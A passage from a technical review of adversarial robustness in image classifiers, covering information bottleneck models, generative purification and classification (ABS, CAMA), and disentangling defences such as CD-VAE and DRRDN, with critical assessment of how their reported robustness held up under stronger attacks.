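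On MNIST, a good setting of β left about ten bits of information per image in the code. Telling ten digits apart takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and accuracy collapsed once β reduced the code below that. Alemi and colleagues then ran an attack that searches for the smallest successful change under the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images. Ordinary networks scored 0% against it, and the bottleneck networks did much better over a broad range of β. But the bottleneck networks were also surprisingly robust when β was close to zero and the code was hardly compressed, so compression can't be the whole explanation. Alemi and colleagues attributed this robustness to the mathematical form of the encoder and classifier together, which is roughly quadratic.

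For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, the bottleneck took its input from the features of a pre-trained network. It reached 80.1% accuracy with about 45 bits per image, against 80.4% for the unmodified network. Targeted attacks then altered 30 images so that they would be classified as "soccer ball". The attacks always succeeded on the ordinary networks. On the bottleneck network they missed the target 13 times, and the average perturbation was three times as large as the unmodified network required. The bottleneck reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label the network gave, but all 30 images were still misclassified.

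In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave a reason to doubt such results, which they called obfuscated gradients. An attack may fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. The second case arises when some step has no usable derivative, when randomness changes the gradient from one draw to the next, or when the gradient shrinks almost to zero, as in the autoencoders that GRILL attacked.

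In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), including Alemi himself, looked for this problem. They began with the large-budget sanity check, using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every MNIST image into the same solid grey. Accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing, so the attack was failing. They then ran 40-step PGD at ε = 0.2 with more and more random restarts, and robust accuracy fell to zero.

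Korshunova and colleagues also tested a later variant on CIFAR-10, the conditional entropy bottleneck, which pulls each code towards a centre for its class. Fischer and Alemi had reported in 2020 that it could beat adversarial training with no loss of clean accuracy. Under 20-step PGD with a single start, however, some undefended networks were more accurate than an adversarially trained one, which scored 45.8%, so the attack was plainly too weak. Korshunova and colleagues switched to stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard set designed to need little tuning. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The best bottleneck network kept 15.8%, and results varied a lot between random seeds. The loss was flat in most directions around the attacked images, so the gradient gave the attacks little guidance.

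They also built a toy problem in which the ideal bottleneck ought to succeed. One feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. A second feature ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. One bit from the first feature is enough, so the best code ignores the second. The network trained with the bottleneck still used both, and shifting the second feature by 1 fooled it.

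Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, tested more directly whether disentangling helps. They trained a β-VAE together with a small classifier that predicts the label from its 100-dimensional code, and added an ℓ1 penalty to make the classifier rely on only the few relevant dimensions. This did not make the classifier robust. With the penalty strength that did best on clean MNIST images, accuracy fell from 94% to 14% under PGD at ε = 0.075, and to 5% at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the accuracy of the most robust version fell from 72% to 26% at ε = 0.025. Changing how much information the code could hold had no consistent effect.

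The decoder was more useful. When the classifier mistook a 0 for a 6, the decoder tended to draw a 6, so the reconstruction no longer matched the input. A detector that used only the reconstruction error distinguished attacked MNIST images from clean ones about 98% of the time. However, PGD had targeted only the classifier. An attacker who also kept the reconstruction error low might have evaded the detector.

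In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) derive a closer approximation to the original bottleneck objective and report significantly better robustness. Models trained this way still need to be tested with the restarts and stronger attacks that exposed weaknesses in earlier models.

### Cleaning the image first

The second approach, adversarial purification, leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to reconstruct each image before the classifier labels it. Defense-VAE, from 2018, trains a VAE on pairs of images, with the attacked version as input and the clean original as the target output. PuVAE, from 2019, makes one reconstruction for each possible class and keeps the one closest to the input. Other purification defences use different generative models. Defense-GAN uses a generative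 adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and PixelDefend uses a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

Purification assumes that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images and that the generative model will move them back towards those images. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, give two reasons why this fails. First, many adversarial examples still look like normal data, so the model has nothing to correct. Second, purification leaves the classifier itself as fragile as before. If a natural-looking image fools the classifier, the attacker only has to find an input that the purifier turns into that image.

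Purifiers looked strong in early tests largely because their gradients were hard to compute. Many of them run a search or a long chain of steps for every image, which is difficult to differentiate through. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this by substituting an approximation in the backward pass. A purifier returns nearly the image it received, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function there. Several defences that relied on generative models lost much of their reported robustness this way. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) finds that such defences have no demonstrable advantage over ordinary classifiers with adversarial training, and suggests that this may be partly because generative models are themselves open to attack.

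### Choosing the class that best explains the image

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the image is among the members of each class, and gets the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) · p(c)

Here p(y) is how common class y is, and the sum runs over all classes. The ELBO of a VAE trained on class y stands in for log p(x|y).

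Suppose two classes, 3 and 8, are equally common. The closest image to x that the "3" model can generate is at distance 2, and the closest from the "8" model is at distance 3. If the decoder's pixel noise has a standard deviation of 1, and we ignore the penalty on the codes, the log-probabilities of x are −2²/2 = −2 and −3²/2 = −4.5, plus a shared constant. The image is then about 12 times (e^2.5) as probable under "3", and Bayes' rule gives 3 a probability of 92%. An attacker who moves x by ε can raise the first distance and lower the second by at most ε each. The distances cannot become equal until ε reaches 0.5, so no attack with a smaller perturbation can change the answer.

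Schott and colleagues built their "analysis by synthesis" model (ABS) on this principle and derived a guarantee of the same kind. They trained one VAE for each of the ten digits. Because encoders are networks that an attacker can fool, they used them only in training. To classify an image, the system tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, takes the best and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent, which makes every prediction slow. It then compares how well the ten models fit the image. A small constant added to every score makes the probabilities nearly equal when no digit fits, so the model doesn't assign high probability to any digit for images that look like noise. A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

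They attacked these models with a wide range of methods, including some that don't need gradients and one designed for ABS, and kept the most successful attack for each image. The table gives the resulting accuracy on MNIST. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
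| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Adversarial training gives the best results under the norm used in training but does badly under the others. ABS is far more robust under ℓ2, and many of its adversarial examples look like something between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too. The variety of attacks mattered, because gradient-based attacks left the adversarially trained network with at least 88% accuracy under ℓ2, while an attack that uses only the network's final decisions cut that to 37%.

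The second row shows how much of the ℓ∞ robustness comes from rounding pixels to black or white rather than from generative modelling. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding sets it back to 0, so an ordinary network with rounded pixels keeps 64% accuracy. Without rounding, ABS keeps 8%. Rounding can't explain the ℓ2 robustness of ABS, part of which is proven. The guaranteed ℓ2 distance averages 0.69, provided the search finds the best code for each digit. The median distance at which attacks succeeded was 2.3, and it is unclear from these tests how much of the gap a better attack would close.

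Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, worked on the same idea at about the same time but kept the encoder, which needs only ten samples per class. They compared several ways of connecting image, label and latent code. In the most robust design, a single code generates both the image and the label. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, its accuracy under PGD was 31%, compared with 6% to 9% for the other three generative designs. But a variant of PGD with momentum reduced its accuracy to 5%. On a two-class problem, aeroplanes against frogs from CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 50%, its accuracy was 66% under PGD and 38% under the momentum variant at ε = 0.1.

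Ghosh and colleagues (2018) used a single VAE for all classes. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians with one component per class, and the component nearest to an image's code gives the label. The system can also reject an image if its code lies far from every component or its reconstruction is poor.

### How one generative classifier broke

Li and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients by trying attacks that don't differentiate through the model. They concluded that the gradients were sound because these attacks did worse than PGD. The comparison shows only that PGD was the strongest attack they tried. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that even extremely large perturbation budgets, such as ε = 0.5 on MNIST, had not reduced the accuracy to zero.

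The classifier's score for each class is the sum of four terms: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label from the code, and the log-probabilities of the code under the prior and under the encoder. Standard attacks target the whole sum, averaged over random codes. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the label error differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 random codes instead of ten, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). The part of the model meant to explain the image therefore had almost no effect on the decision, and in practice the model was an ordinary classifier that predicted the label from a noisy code.

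Because of the noise, the model misclassified the same unaltered MNIST image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting it repeatedly. A few thousand random perturbations, made without using gradients, reduced accuracy to below 50%.

Tramèr and colleagues did not establish whether their attacks would also work on ABS. The shortcut they used can't be applied to ABS, because it has no separate label predictor and classifies an image by how well each of its models can reproduce it.

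### Separating the causes of an image

None of these classifiers is designed to separate robust from fragile information. In *Disentangled Deep Autoencoding Regularization for Robust Image Classification* (2019), Duan, Min and colleagues describe their method as the first defence based on disentangling. It uses an ordinary autoencoder, without sampling, whose encoder produces an appearance code and a geometric code. One decoder generates an undeformed image from the appearance code, and the other turns the geometric code into a displacement for every pixel. The model is trained so that warping the image by these displacements reproduces the input, which pushes texture into the appearance code and shape into the geometric code.

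Attack success rates fell sharply on simple data. On MNIST, the success rate of the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 dropped from 97% to 16%. On 50 faces from the FaceScrub data set, a multi-step attack at ε = 0.05 succeeded 61% of the time instead of almost always. On CIFAR-10, the gain under a three-step attack shrank from 13 points at the smallest perturbation budget to under 2 at the largest.

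These figures are weak evidence of robustness to a serious attacker. The attack used only three steps, and adversarial examples made on another network fooled the defended model about as often as the undefended one. By the grey-image check, ε = 0.5 should reduce any classifier to guessing if pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, yet the model still got 61.5% right. The design is also a weak test of disentangling. The classifier receives both codes, so a perturbation to either can affect the result.

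Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, dropped the decoder and tried to separate the robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Two encoders produce a robust code and a non-robust code, and a shared classifier can use either or both. Suppose a small perturbation makes the network classify a cat as a dog. The image's robust features still belong to a cat, and by assumption its non-robust features now belong to a dog. The model is therefore trained to predict "cat" from the robust code of the attacked image and "dog" from its non-robust code.

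With a large network on CIFAR-10, the robust code kept 21.7% accuracy under a white-box ℓ∞ attack. AAT++, an improved version that also applies ordinary adversarial training to the robust code, reached 39.9%, the same as adversarial training alone. Using both codes together gave 94.1% on clean images, against 90.0% for adversarial training, but reaching 39.9% under attack requires switching to the robust code alone, which gets 88.7% on clean images. Disentangling preserved information that adversarial training discards, but the robustness came largely from adversarial training. CD-VAE, a 2021 method that splits images in a similar way, went back to using a decoder.

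CAMA, which Zhang, Zhang and Li proposed in 2020, is a generative classifier that treats the perturbation as a cause in its own right. It assumes that three things produce an image: the label y, a manipulation m, and everything else, z. The classifier considers all possible values of the last two:

p(y|x) ∝ p(y) · ∫ p(x|y, z, m) · p(z) · p(m) dz dm

If an attack makes an image of a cat look slightly wrong, a model without m can only account for the change by altering the label y or z. CAMA can attribute the change to m and keep the label. This is disentangling in the supervised sense, because part of the code is reserved for the attacker's changes. The defence depends on the model having learned what manipulations look like, and it fails if the attacker can produce a change that the model attributes to y.

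### Why success on digits did not carry over to photographs

In 2024 another team, Zhang and colleagues, re-tested CAMA on CIFAR-10. It classified 32.19% of clean images correctly, but under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ bound its accuracy fell to 3.38%, which is worse than guessing. The low clean accuracy is typical of the family. ABS got 54% on clean CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary experiment, and two of Li and colleagues' fully generative designs got less than half right. Li and colleagues cite a much deeper model, which generates images pixel by pixel and reached 72.4%, far below the 93.6% of the ordinary network they compared against.

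Part of the explanation is that a generative classifier has to model the whole image to compare classes, and most of a photograph has nothing to do with its class. Naming one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the "frog" model reconstructs grass slightly better than the "deer" model, a deer on grass may be classified as a frog, because the background covers more pixels than the animal. MNIST digits have an empty background, so almost everything the model has to model is part of the digit. Li and colleagues also suspect that scoring reconstructions by squared error per pixel contributes to the problem, since it penalises a texture shifted by one pixel as heavily as a wrong one. Diffusion models later made generative classifiers far more competitive on photographs.

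Li and colleagues' own remedy was to fit the generative classifier to features from the middle of VGG16, a pre-trained image network. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, but it also gave attackers an ordinary network to target. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed an input until its VGG features matched those of an image from another class. The rest of the system then received what looked like a normal image of the wrong class. The attack succeeded every time and evaded the detector that Li and colleagues had added to reject suspicious inputs.

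Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, combined this remedy with CAMA. Their model takes both the original image and its VGG features, and assumes that the label, a perturbation and other factors jointly generate them. Clean accuracy was 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80% under 30-step PGD at ε = 0.05 and was about 50% at ε = 0.1. They measured the PGD budget in the ℓ2 norm, so these figures can't be compared with the ℓ∞ results above.

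The perturbation variable, m, may have less effect than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained only on clean images with m fixed at zero, and their stated objective has no term for the network that infers m, yet the system samples m from that network at test time. They attribute the robustness to better interpretability, but two of their three measures of interpretability, the size of the perturbation an attacker needs and the number of steps the attack takes, already measure robustness. The third is how much accuracy a model loses when it is retrained on images without the pixels that matter most to it. By that measure, Li and colleagues' most robust design scores below plain VGG16, although it resists attack better.

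Zhao and colleagues tested the model with the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and PGD, all general-purpose attacks of the kind that had also failed against Li and colleagues' classifier. An adaptive test would average the gradient over the model's random samples, attack the terms of its score one at a time, and try to match the VGG features of another class. Feature matching might not be enough by itself, because the model also receives the original image. Until someone reports such a test, the 50% is only an upper bound, and the true figure could be lower by an unknown amount.

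## Splitting images into robust and non-robust parts, 2021

If classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features, a defence could find those features and keep them out of the decision. Three methods from 2021 tried this more directly than earlier defences. CD-VAE splits an image into two images that add up to the original. DRRDN splits a network's internal representation into two vectors. A third method sorts the units of a trained network into two groups. Zhao and Mao, who proposed a defence for text in 2022, described such work as mainly VAE-based, but of these three methods only CD-VAE contains a VAE.

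### An image as the sum of two images

Kaiwen Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, asked how little of an image a network needs in order to predict its class. Their model, the class-disentangled VAE (CD-VAE), writes an image as

x = G(x) + (x − G(x))

where G(x) is the VAE's reconstruction. A classifier D receives only the remainder, R(x) = x − G(x). The VAE and the classifier train together to minimise

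−E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · log D(R(x))[y]

where D(R(x))[y] is the probability that D gives to the correct class. The first two terms are the loss of a β-VAE, and the third is an ordinary classification loss with weight γ.

The classifier receives only what the VAE fails to reconstruct. If a pixel has the value 0.70 and the VAE reconstructs it as 0.65, the classifier receives 0.05. If the reconstruction were perfect, the classifier would receive a blank image and do no better than chance, so the classification loss pushes the VAE to reconstruct badly any details that reveal the class. A larger γ strengthens this effect. Background colours and lighting help the reconstruction but reveal little about the class, so they go into G(x). On photographs of animals, R(x) consisted mostly of sparse details such as a dog's ears and nose or a parrot's eyes.

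The weight β works as it does in the β-VAE. Kaiwen Yang and colleagues set it to 0.2, a weaker penalty than in an ordinary VAE. So CD-VAE uses the labels to disentangle the two images from each other, rather than relying on each code dimension having its own factor.

They then attacked an ordinary classifier with PGD, passed the attacked images through CD-VAE, and measured how much each part had changed. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 5.60, while R(x) changed by 5.42 and G(x) by 1.11. On a 203-class subset of ImageNet, the perturbation measured 39.1, while R(x) changed by 41.0 and G(x) by 16.6. They concluded that attacks mainly distort R(x), the part of the image essential to the class.

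The VAE's limited ability to reconstruct images could also explain these numbers. A VAE with a narrow code produces blurry images and can't reproduce a faint pattern of noise unlike anything in its training data. Whatever it fails to reproduce ends up in the remainder, R(x), so most of a small perturbation would land there even if the classification loss had no influence on the split. Repeating the measurement on a VAE trained with γ = 0 would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report this.

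Where the perturbation falls also depends on the classifier under attack. When they attacked an adversarially trained network instead, the two parts changed by similar amounts, 4.14 in G(x) and 4.68 in R(x). This makes sense if an attacker changes whatever the classifier relies on. An ordinary classifier trained on whole images scored 92.7% on R(x) alone and 18.9% on G(x) alone, so it was hardly using G(x), and an attacker had little reason to change it.

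G(x) still contained a lot of class information. A new classifier trained on it reached 75.3% on CIFAR-10, even with γ set high. The defence depends on this incomplete separation, because it discards R(x), the part that is best for classification, and classifies G(x).

### Detection, and two kinds of defence

To detect attacks, Kaiwen Yang and colleagues used R(x) in place of x as the input to several existing detectors, which measure how unusual an image's features are compared with those of clean training images. They scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. On the ImageNet subset, using R(x) raised one detector's AUC against the fast gradient sign method from 70.3% to 99.6%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC against PGD from 95.4% to 99.8% for a detector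 based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together.

Those attacks targeted only the classifier. In a harder test, the attacker also tried to keep the Mahalanobis distance small, and the AUC under ℓ∞ fell to 90.7% with R(x) and 77.6% without it. The split still helped a good deal, but at an AUC of 90.7%, a randomly chosen attacked image looks less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 9% of the time.

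The grey-box defence reconstructs each image and passes G(x) to a classifier trained on such reconstructions. The attacker knows an ordinary classifier trained on whole images but does not know the VAE. On CIFAR-10, the defence classified 86.8% of clean images correctly and 77.05% under PGD with ε = 8/255. On the ImageNet subset, it scored 52.5% under attack, while clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 65.3%. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 19.4% against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

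For the CIFAR-10 defence, the team chose γ = 0.002, a thousandth of the value that best balanced classification and reconstruction. How strongly this affects the VAE depends on the scale of the reconstruction term, but such a small γ suggests that the defence needed little separation of class information, and it makes the system look much like the earlier purifiers.

The 77.05% can't be taken as the system's robustness, because the attacker computed the perturbations on one classifier and the defender used another. HGD, a rival defence that removes noise before classification, scored 75.93% in the same grey-box test but 0.0% once the attacker could differentiate through the whole system. APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generative adversarial network, fell from 59.28% to 0.0%.

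Wang and colleagues' decoder-free method shows the same effect. Its robust code kept 21.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targeted that code, but 59.5% when the attacker targeted the robust and non-robust codes combined.

The grey-box comparison with adversarial training is also uneven. CD-VAE appears 25 points better than an adversarially trained network, which has 51.7% accuracy under PGD. But that is close to the network's 49.0% under a direct white-box attack, so the perturbations seem to have been made specifically for it. Perturbations made on an undefended network reduce accuracy much less. In the DRRDN experiments, an adversarially trained network kept 79.55% accuracy against them. CD-VAE's grey-box advantage might disappear if both defences were tested against the same kind of perturbation.

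### CD-VAE when the attacker knows everything

For the white-box setting, Kaiwen Yang and colleagues added adversarial training. The attacker now maximises the loss of the classifier that works on G(x), with the VAE included in the gradient:

maximise −log D_G(G(x + δ))[y] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training then pairs right and wrong labels, as Wang and colleagues had done a year earlier. D_G learns to predict the correct class from G(x + δ), and the other classifier learns to predict D_G's most probable wrong class from R(x + δ). This forces the VAE to move the misleading information from G into R. The extra training applies only to images that D_G gets wrong or nearly wrong.

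The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns use AutoAttack. JPEG perturbs the image's frequencies, and ReColor changes its colours. The last column averages accuracy over the attacks that a method did not train on. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. PAT is adversarial training that uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, and limits the attack by that measure.

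| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | ReColor | StAdv | Unseen attacks, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 30.2% | 54.5% | 4.8% | 27.2% |
| TRADES (ℓ∞) | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | – | 60.6% | 9.2% | 31.0% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 48.7% | 71.0% | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CD-VAE (trained on ℓ∞) | 81.2% | 40.5% | 43.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 27.4% | 51.4% |

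CD-VAE was the most accurate method against JPEG and ReColor. It also had the highest mean accuracy over unseen attacks, though only 1.1 points above PAT's. Under ℓ∞, the norm it trained on, it did 8.5 points worse than plain adversarial training. It gave up some robustness to the familiar attack but gained a good deal against unfamiliar ones. A defender who can't predict the form of the attack might accept that tradeoff.

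It is hard to say how much of this comes from disentangling, because the experiments compare CD-VAE only with differently built systems, so reconstruction, adversarial training and the split all vary at once. The natural control would be the same VAE and classifier with ordinary adversarial training, but without the step that sends wrong-class information to R(x). The paper also gives no white-box result for CD-VAE without adversarial training.

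### Two vectors inside the network

In *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, Shuo Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) split the network's internal representation instead of the pixels. They assumed that every image's representation mixes a class-specific part with a class-irrelevant part, and that a perturbation ideally changes only the class-irrelevant part. An ordinary classifier uses both parts, so the perturbation still misleads it. Their network, DRRDN, tries to separate the two.

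An encoder turns an image into a representation z. Two small networks, called disentanglers, then extract a class-specific vector z_s and a class-irrelevant vector z_i. Training runs on clean images and on PGD versions of them, with six losses:

- A classifier learns to predict the label from z_s, for clean and attacked images alike. This is ordinary adversarial training applied to one part of the representation.
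- A discriminator learns to tell clean images from attacked ones, using either vector.
- The class-specific disentangler learns to fool the discriminator, so that z_s gives no sign of an attack.
- The class-irrelevant disentangler learns to make the label classifier as uncertain as possible about z_i.
- A penalty discourages mutual information between z_s and z_i.
- A reconstructor r has to rebuild z from the two vectors, with the loss ‖r(z_s, z_i) − z‖².

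The mutual information needs an estimate, which comes from a further network T that scores pairs of vectors:

I(z_s; z_i) ≈ mean of T over matched pairs − log(mean of e^T over shuffled pairs)

A matched pair comes from one image, and a shuffled pair combines vectors from two. If T gives every pair the same score c, the estimate is c − log(e^c) = 0. If T scores matched pairs 1 and shuffled pairs 0, the estimate is 1 nat. FactorVAE uses the same shuffling idea to estimate total correlation. The reconstructor guards against a trivial solution in which z_i contains nothing and therefore shares no information with z_s.

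At test time the system uses only the encoder, the class-specific disentangler and the classifier. Together they form an ordinary feedforward network without sampling or purification, so a standard white-box attack can use gradients computed through the whole network.

Shuo Yang and colleagues train z_i, the "non-robust" part of DRRDN's representation, to contain no information about the label and to indicate whether an image has been attacked. It therefore differs from non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues defined them, which predict the label. If a brittle pattern does predict the label, the classification loss still encourages the model to encode it in z_s, and only the training on attacked images discourages this.

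### What the aligned distributions guarantee

Shuo Yang and colleagues prove that, when the discriminator and the disentangler have both reached their optimum, z_s has the same distribution on clean images as on attacked ones. The argument comes from generative adversarial networks. Write p for the distribution of z_s on clean images and p′ for its distribution on attacked ones. The best possible discriminator estimates the probability that a vector came from a clean image as

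p / (p + p′)

If a certain vector is three times as common among clean images, this gives 75%. Substituting the formula into the disentangler's loss turns the loss into

2 · JS(p ‖ p′) − log 4

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore at its lowest when p = p′, and the discriminator can do no better than answer 50% every time.

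They argue that this alignment should narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy. But equal distributions do not guarantee that each image keeps its vector under attack. An attack could swap the vectors of cats and dogs. If there were as many cats as dogs, the overall distribution would stay the same, but every answer would be wrong. Only the classification loss on attacked images rules this out, and adversarial training already includes that loss. The proof also assumes a perfect optimum and covers only the attacks used in training.

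On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the improvement was real but small. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table maximises a different loss from PGD's.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.53% | 45.49% | 44.97% | 46.95% |
| TRADES | 84.66% | 50.91% | 50.32% | 49.11% |
| DRRDN | 85.76% | 52.32% | 52.21% | 51.33% |

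DRRDN was more accurate than TRADES on both clean and attacked images. The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under 40-step PGD was 33.4 points for DRRDN and 33.8 for TRADES, so aligning the distributions barely narrowed it.

DRRDN was not tested against AutoAttack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, most of the CIFAR-10 defences listed had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. Among eight of the strongest, the change ranged from almost nothing to a drop of 4.6 points. DRRDN would still be a respectable form of adversarial training after a 4.6-point drop, but the drop would be larger than its lead over TRADES.

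### The evidence from removing parts of DRRDN

The team ran its ablation, removing one part of the method at a time, only on MNIST. The full method scored 97.55% under 40-step PGD, compared with 97.32% without the reconstructor and 96.88% without the mutual-information penalty. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, those drops amount to 23 and 67 images. Without repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance, the 23-image drop is weak evidence that the reconstructor helps. The 67-image drop is more interesting because it puts DRRDN slightly below TRADES, which scored 96.95%.

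The term aimed most directly at separating the two vectors therefore contributed more than the reconstruction did. This mildly supports disentangling, but it does not support the idea that a defence of this kind needs a decoder. Shuo Yang and colleagues did not report results without the discriminator, or whether the same order holds on CIFAR-10, where the robust accuracies leave much more room for differences.

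They also tested the separation by taking one vector from a clean MNIST image and the other from its attacked version, rebuilding a full representation from the pair, and giving it to a standard classifier fine-tuned on such mixtures. With both vectors from the clean image, accuracy was 99.31%. Replacing z_s with its attacked version lowered this only to 99.02%, while replacing z_i lowered it to 95.82%. With both from the attacked image, it was 95.01%. Most of the attack's effect had gone into z_i, as they intended. However, z_i was not entirely irrelevant to the class, since changing it altered some of the classifier's answers.

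### Sorting the units of a trained network

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022, first presented at a conference in 2021), Kim, Lee and Ro used networks that had already gone through adversarial training and did not train a new model to do the splitting. They examined how much noise each unit of the last convolutional layer could tolerate, where a unit is a channel, one of the feature maps that the layer produces.

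For each image X with features Z, they add Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation σ_k in every channel k. They then search for the values that minimise

cross-entropy(Y, prediction from Z + noise) + β · Σ_k ½ (s_k²/σ_k² + ln(σ_k²/s_k²) − 1)

Here Y is the true label and s_k is the natural variation of channel k. The first term is low when the network still predicts the true label despite the noise. The second, a KL divergence, is zero when the noise matches the channel's natural variation. A channel counts as robust if σ_k² ends up larger than the greatest natural variance of any channel, and as non-robust otherwise. To test a group, they set all other channels to zero and classify with the rest of the network.

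On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network scored 51.6% under PGD with all its channels, 96.6% with only the robust ones and 29.4% with only the non-robust ones. Across two networks and three attacks, scores with only the robust channels ranged from 96.6% to 99.9%.

These scores don't measure how well a defence would work. The clearest sign is that the robust channels also scored 98.7% on clean images, while the complete network scored 82.6%. Choosing which channels to delete can add information about an image's label, even though deleting them adds none about the image itself. For example, if three channels favour "cat" and five favour "dog", someone who knows that the picture is of a cat can keep only the three, and the network will answer correctly. The search does something similar, because its loss includes the true label.

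The formula ties the choice even more closely to the label. The second term pulls σ_k back towards s_k whenever σ_k is larger, so at the optimum σ_k can stay above the channel's natural variation only if the extra noise makes the correct label more probable. In the tests on attacked images, the sorting also came from the clean version of each image. A defender would therefore need the clean image and its label, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

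The method is more useful as an analysis. When Kim and colleagues repeated the sorting on successfully attacked images, the non-robust channels alone predicted the attacker's wrong class about 95% of the time under PGD on CIFAR-10, and about 64% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Some of this agreement follows from the procedure, because when a network gives a wrong answer, removing the channels that support the right one will tend to leave channels that support the wrong one. Pictures generated to activate each group were also recognisable. If an attack had changed the network's answer from deer to frog, the non-robust channels tended to produce something froglike, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had described non-robust features as incomprehensible to people.

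The method can locate robustness produced by adversarial training but does not create any, so the separation worked only because the networks had undergone that training. In networks with standard training, the channels classified as non-robust were more accurate than those classified as robust.

An attacker, unlike a defender, may use the true label. Kim and colleagues built an attack that enlarges the gradient flowing through the non-robust channels, and it reduced the wide network's accuracy to 17.1%. AutoAttack reduced it only to 49.8%, but the two attacks measured their budgets in different norms. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a fairer comparison because it used the same settings as theirs, and it reduced accuracy to 45.5%. Enlarging the gradient through the robust channels instead reduced accuracy to 28.9%. Most of the extra drop relative to Carlini–Wagner therefore came from enlarging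 the gradient through either set of channels, and targeting the non-robust ones added about 12 points.

### Three architectures and two theories of the attack

The methods have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Method | What it splits | Decoder | Basis of the decision | Needs the true label at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-VAE | the pixels | a VAE that rebuilds the image | G(x), the part that ordinary attacks change least | no |
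| DRRDN | the encoder's output | a deterministic network that rebuilds features | the class-specific vector | no |
| Kim and colleagues | channels of a trained network | none | the robust channels | yes |

DRRDN is laid out like an autoencoder, but its encoder returns a single representation instead of a distribution, and its loss has no prior. Its reconstructor never produces an image, so DRRDN doesn't have to account for every pixel. Kim and colleagues use Gaussian noise and a KL term, as the variational information bottleneck does, and their method doesn't generate anything.

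CD-VAE and DRRDN also give opposite accounts of where a perturbation goes. In CD-VAE it goes mainly into the class-essential part of the image, while in DRRDN it goes into the class-irrelevant part of the representation. The results are compatible because DRRDN is trained to put the perturbation there, whereas CD-VAE's finding concerns attacks on a separate classifier. But the difference means that neither team discovered a natural boundary between robust and non-robust information, since the boundary depends on the loss and the attacker's target.

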